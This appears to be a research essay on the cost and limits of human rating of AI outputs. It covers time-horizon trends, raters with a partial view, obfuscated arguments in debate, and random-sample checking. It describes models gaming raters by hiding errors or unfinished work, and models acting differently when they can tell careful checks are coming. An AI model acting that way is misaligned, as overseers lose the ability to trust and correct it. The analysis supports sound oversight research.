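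Measuring how long tasks take is already getting more expensive for developers. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost more than $1 million. That implies over $300 an hour, so $100 an hour may be too low for specialists who can do such work.

Qualified people may run out before the money does. In the steepest case, the ratings would take 680,000 hours after one year, or full-time work for about 340 people, and ten times that a year later. Competition for these people would probably drive up their pay. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* argues that all the human labor available would not be enough to make AI systems robustly safe, so models will probably have to learn from fewer examples.

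### How far to trust the trend

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their current length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, and doubling times changed by less than 10%. That still permits growth of 8-fold to 13-fold a year. If the human times contain a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people, the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and 10,000 ratings could currently cost from $2.9 million to $15.5 million.

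A tenfold increase in task length also doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that took 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily, so going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks required a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Today's time horizons are well above 30 minutes, but the pattern may change again for tasks that take weeks.

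In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that such trends greatly overstate what models do in real work. Naam calculates that extrapolating METR's measure at an 80% success rate gives a horizon 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. If the 27-hour figure were also 33 times too high, each output to be rated would represent 49 minutes of work, and a check lasting a quarter of that time would cost about $20 instead of $675. This comparison is rough because the 27 hours refer to a 50% success rate, whereas Naam's ratios are for 80%.

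The two sets of results are partly compatible. METR's 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, and many of these tasks may take a human rater little time. Developers need raters most for messier work, where Naam finds shorter horizons. The steep increase in cost could therefore come later for this work, although an hour of it may also take longer to check than an hour of programming with good tests.

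### Raters who see only part of the work

A developer who cannot afford a 68-hour check may settle for a one-hour check, which covers only part of the work. Lang and colleagues' proof about raters with a partial view shows what training does in this situation. A rater scores what she believes happened, so for any way the model might behave:

average score = true quality + average overestimate − average underestimate

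RLHF favors the behavior with the highest average score. If that behavior is actually worse than another the model could have chosen, raters must have overestimated it more or underestimated it less. A model that installs software, for example, can lead raters to overestimate its work more by suppressing error messages so that the log looks clean. It can lead them to underestimate its work less by writing a long log that documents every successful step. That log is accurate, but the time might have been better spent on the installation.

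Suppose one model completes 90% of a job and lists what remains, and raters score it 85. Another completes 70% and hides what remains, and raters score it 95. Training will favor the second model's behavior even though every rater honestly reports what she believes. Giving the same raters a bonus for honesty would not help, but a longer check does, because it makes them less likely to underrate the first model or overrate the second.

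### Flaws that nobody can find quickly

A flaw can be very hard for raters to find even when they are shown everything. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, encountered this problem when they tested debates about physics questions with human debaters and judges. Each debater broke an answer into smaller claims. The debaters then argued about one of those claims, and continued until they reached one simple enough for the judge to decide.

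The researchers had hoped that an honest debater would lead the judge to the flaw in a dishonest argument. But a dishonest debater could often build an argument with many steps, a few of which were wrong, without either debater knowing which ones. She does this by arguing for a series of supporting claims, each of which is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong and she uses ten such claims, all independent, the chance that all ten are true is less than 0.1%. The honest debater knows that something is wrong but can only say that each step has a small chance of being false.

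Barnes and Christiano give a simplified example using a huge number that a standard test shows is not prime, although nobody has publicly found its factors. A dishonest debater who insists that it has no prime factors can split this into two claims, that there are none below some value X and that there are none above it. At least one claim is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to work, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They found no similar way to expose the physics arguments.

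If a rater checks a small random sample of an argument's steps, her chance of missing every flaw follows roughly the same formula as a faulty program's chance of passing random tests. If a 1,000-step argument has one flaw, a rater who checks 50 steps will miss it 95% of the time, and she would have to check 950 steps for a 95% chance of finding it. If it has 60 flaws, she will find at least one about 95% of the time by checking 50 steps. Random checks therefore work if the argument is short enough to check almost completely, or if only a large number of flaws could make its conclusion wrong. Barnes and Christiano believe many important decisions cannot rest on arguments of either kind.

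Long arguments are also harder to trust when they are correct. If an argument depends on 100 steps all being right and a rater is 99% sure of each one, she can be only 37% sure of the conclusion, assuming her doubts about different steps are unrelated. Judges in the physics debates often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to favor the honest side, which the researchers considered unreasonable to expect.

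A single mistake can also make a long project fail. In Epoch AI's pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra produced a false finding because it had set one output limit too low. But not all work is this fragile. One clumsy paragraph doesn't make a report useless, and a broken part of a program may cause an obvious test failure.

### Whether a larger budget would be enough

Researchers disagree about whether more money can reduce the shortfall in checking or whether some outputs would be beyond human checkers on any budget. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, considers the first case more important. An AI system may take so many actions that people can't spend enough time on all of them, even though a person could eventually understand each one. The budget per action then determines how subtle a problem people can detect.

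Shlegeris accepts that some actions could be too subtle for an AI project to detect even if it spent its entire budget investigating them. But much of the danger may come from early powerful models that are not much smarter than people. Such a model could hardly hide a dangerous action from a whole project investigating it, though it might easily hide one from a reviewer who has an hour.

The argument for a difference in kind is that some reasoning may have no version that people can check in a feasible time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation short enough for an AI system to judge can become far too long when it is put in a form that a person can judge. If the human version needs the square of the number of steps in the AI version, an AI computation of 10,000 steps becomes 100 million steps, which would take one person about 14 years of full-time work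 at one step per second. Earlier theory suggested that debate could spare people from reading all those steps, but it assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power and could always find the flaw.

Existing evidence mostly supports Shlegeris for ordinary tasks. Accuracy was much higher when readers had time to read a whole QuALITY story, and when specialists rather than outsiders answered GPQA questions. But paying for expertise works only as long as some people have enough of it, and AI models now outperform those specialists on GPQA.

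Even if more time always helps raters, a reliable rating may take more time than a developer can afford. Suppose rater time costs $100 an hour, and raters approve 48% of wrong programs after ten minutes. If each doubling of their time halves that share, they would approve 6% after 80 minutes, at a cost of $133 per rating. If each doubling cuts the share by only a fifth, getting down to 5% would take about 170 hours and cost $17,000 per rating. For a developer, how quickly raters improve with time can matter as much as whether a perfect check is possible in principle.

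No experiment has measured that rate for persuasive AI outputs. Researchers could measure it by randomly giving programmers 10 minutes, 80 minutes or almost 11 hours to judge each program. With 170 wrong and 170 correct programs in each group, the experiment would take about 4,100 hours and cost $410,000. Shlegeris calls for research on how the quality of human checking changes with the resources spent on it, for example when people search code for deliberately hidden weaknesses.

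Paying more does not always make a rating faster. A 68-hour check takes one person more than eight working days, and splitting it among several people requires each of them to learn the background. If the model keeps training in the meantime, the rating describes an older version of it. Shlegeris notes that late ratings make this kind of training less effective, and that AI agents may sit idle waiting for approval.

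### Careful checks on a random sample

Developers can reduce the cost by giving every output a quick check and a random sample a careful one. The expected number of errors that the careful checks find is:

errors found = sample size × share of outputs that are wrong × share of errors that a careful check catches

Suppose 10,000 outputs have passed a quick check, but 5% of them are wrong. Experts then spend 6.75 hours on each of 200 randomly chosen outputs. At $100 an hour, this costs $135,000, compared with $6.75 million for checking all 10,000. The sample contains about ten wrong outputs, and experts who catch 90% of errors find about nine of them.

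The developer can now estimate that experts would reject 4.5% of the outputs, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Planted errors can help correct this estimate for mistakes the experts miss. Sampling is an inexpensive way to find out how many errors remain, but it removes them very slowly, and about 491 of the 500 wrong outputs are still in the collection.

Rare errors need much larger samples. The table assumes that careful checks catch every error. If they caught 90%, the samples would have to be about 11% larger.

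| Share of outputs that are wrong | Sample for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Cost now | Cost after one year, if checking takes a quarter of task time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | $40,000 | $400,000 |
| 1% | 299 | $200,000 | $2.0 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $2.0 million | $20 million |

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way whether or not anyone will check its work carefully. If the model can detect which outputs will get a careful check, the sample reveals little about the others. A careful check must also be much better than a quick one at finding the errors that matter. If even experts can't find a flaw in seven hours, a larger sample only produces more wrong approvals.

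During training, a developer could try to make up for rare checks with large penalties. Suppose a model earns one point for a convincing wrong answer and nothing for admitting that it failed. If experts check 2% of its outputs and catch 90% of the errors in those outputs, they catch 1.8% of all its wrong answers. The penalty would have to be about 55 points before admitting failure became the better choice. The model would also receive this penalty so rarely that it might learn from it slowly. If an expert mistakenly rejected a correct answer, the model would receive the same penalty.

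### Fewer and better ratings

Another option is to spend the whole budget on a small number of careful ratings and train the reward model on those alone. Shlegeris suggests this could become the best strategy if larger models learn from fewer examples, and considers it an important open question whether they do.

The choice depends partly on how often quick ratings are wrong. If errors are random, each wrong rating cancels out a right one. For a rater with error rate e, a rough rule is:

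value of a rating = (1 − 2e)² perfect ratings

At $100 an hour, $1 million buys 10,000 one-hour ratings or about 1,480 ratings that take 6.75 hours each. If the one-hour ratings are wrong 30% of the time, they are worth about 1,600 perfect ratings. If the longer ratings are wrong 5% of the time, they are worth about 1,200, so the one-hour ratings are the better purchase. But if the one-hour ratings are wrong 40% of the time, they are worth only 400 perfect ratings, and the longer ones are better. The programmers who judged Wen and colleagues' trained model were wrong 45.7% of the time. At that error rate, 10,000 ratings would be worth only about 74 perfect ones.

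This rule overvalues quick ratings when wrong answers are persuasive. Random errors average out as ratings accumulate, but if most raters make the same mistake, further quick ratings only reinforce it. Careful ratings avoid this if the experts recognize that such answers are wrong.

A reward model trained on a few careful ratings still has to score outputs that no expert has examined. It may do this well if they resemble the rated ones. The ratings provide less guidance when the model being trained takes on longer tasks or learns to make a kind of mistake that was absent from the rated outputs.

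Developers can also combine the methods by training on many quick ratings and using a few careful ones to correct the reward model. Nine detected errors might be enough for this if they share a pattern, such as tangled code that passes a few easy tests, but probably not if each has a different cause.

The developers would have to repeat the careful checks as the model changed. Ten rounds of 200 checks would cost $1.35 million at current task lengths. A year later, the same number of checks would cost $13.6 million if checking still took a quarter of task time.
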